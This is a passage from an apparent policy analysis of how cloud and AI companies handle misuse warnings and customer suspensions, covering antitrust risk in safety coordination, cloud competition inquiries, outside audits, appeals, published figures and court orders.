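A September 2026 lawsuit is relevant to the last row. Subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). This is only an accusation, and several executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But the lawsuit could make company lawyers more cautious about meetings on safety.

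Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

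Guidance is probably enough for sharing technical warning signs, since a company can use them without agreeing on prices, output or whom to serve. A shared list of banned customers is a harder case, but the legal risk would be lower if companies shared only the evidence and each decided for itself whom to ban. A government agency could collect each company's data on computing use and report only that a customer had crossed a threshold, so rivals would not see one another's sales. An exemption for any conversation about safety would be much riskier, because companies could use it to discuss which products to delay.

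In July 2025, an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud services was not working well. It recommended that the authority consider special regulation for Amazon and Microsoft. According to the regulatory news service MLex, Microsoft has since urged the authority not to single out its business software, saying the company faces strong competition in all the markets under investigation.

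In November 2025, the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the extra duties that the EU's Digital Markets Act imposes on the largest platforms. It aimed to finish both within about a year. A third investigation concerned whether the law suits cloud services.

Remedies in such cases often make it cheaper to change providers. This would make honest customers, including AI developers with large amounts of stored data, less dependent on their cloud company. It would also help banned customers move elsewhere, though small customers can already move easily.

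### Audits, appeals and court orders

An outside auditor could check whether a provider treats its partners and rivals alike. Suppose a provider received 200 comparable warnings about customers in which it had invested and 200 about other customers, and suspended the customer in 6% of the first group of cases and 30% of the second. Such a gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The warnings might still differ in seriousness, so the auditor could ask experts to judge a sample without knowing the customers' names. There are too few frontier developers for this kind of comparison, so the auditor would have to examine each decision about them.

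Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. The six include Google, the third-largest cloud company, and SpaceX, which rents chips to others, but not Amazon or Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies.

The promises are voluntary. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An audit of how a company controls its own models might not examine how it treats cloud customers. An auditor the company chooses and pays may hesitate to criticize it, so a regulator should ideally choose the auditor or at least receive the full report.

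Appeals help customers whom a provider has wrongly cut off. The provider would have to give a reason and some of its evidence, and someone outside the team that cut the customer off would review the decision. A hospital or developer might need an answer within days. The provider could keep the account closed during the appeal if there was an immediate danger. But appeals don't address leniency, because customers have no reason to complain when a provider overlooks their misuse.

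Published figures could reveal some of that leniency. Each provider could report how many warnings it received, how many accounts it suspended and how many it restored after an appeal, with separate figures for companies in which it has invested. It could also report how often each government asked it to suspend someone, and how often it agreed. The figures would need an audit, since a provider can lower its warning count by looking less hard for misuse. Figures for a category with only two or three customers might identify them, so some would have to go only to the regulator.

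The law could require a government to get a court order before asking a provider to suspend a customer. This would protect the customer by giving the provider a reason to refuse officials who pressure it with phone calls or public threats. Courts are too slow for an attack in progress, so the law could allow a suspension of, say, 72 hours while the government asked a judge to extend it. Without such a rule, the customer has to challenge the suspension in court afterwards. Anthropic waited six months for the California ruling, and a smaller company that had lost all its computing power might not have survived that long.

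A court order would not have helped Khan, because the sanctions already had legal force. A customer that fears sanctions needs a provider outside the United States or a system it can run itself. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft sells such a system, Azure Local, which can run some types of work while disconnected from Microsoft's cloud for a time. During that time, Microsoft is less able to see or stop what the customer does with it.
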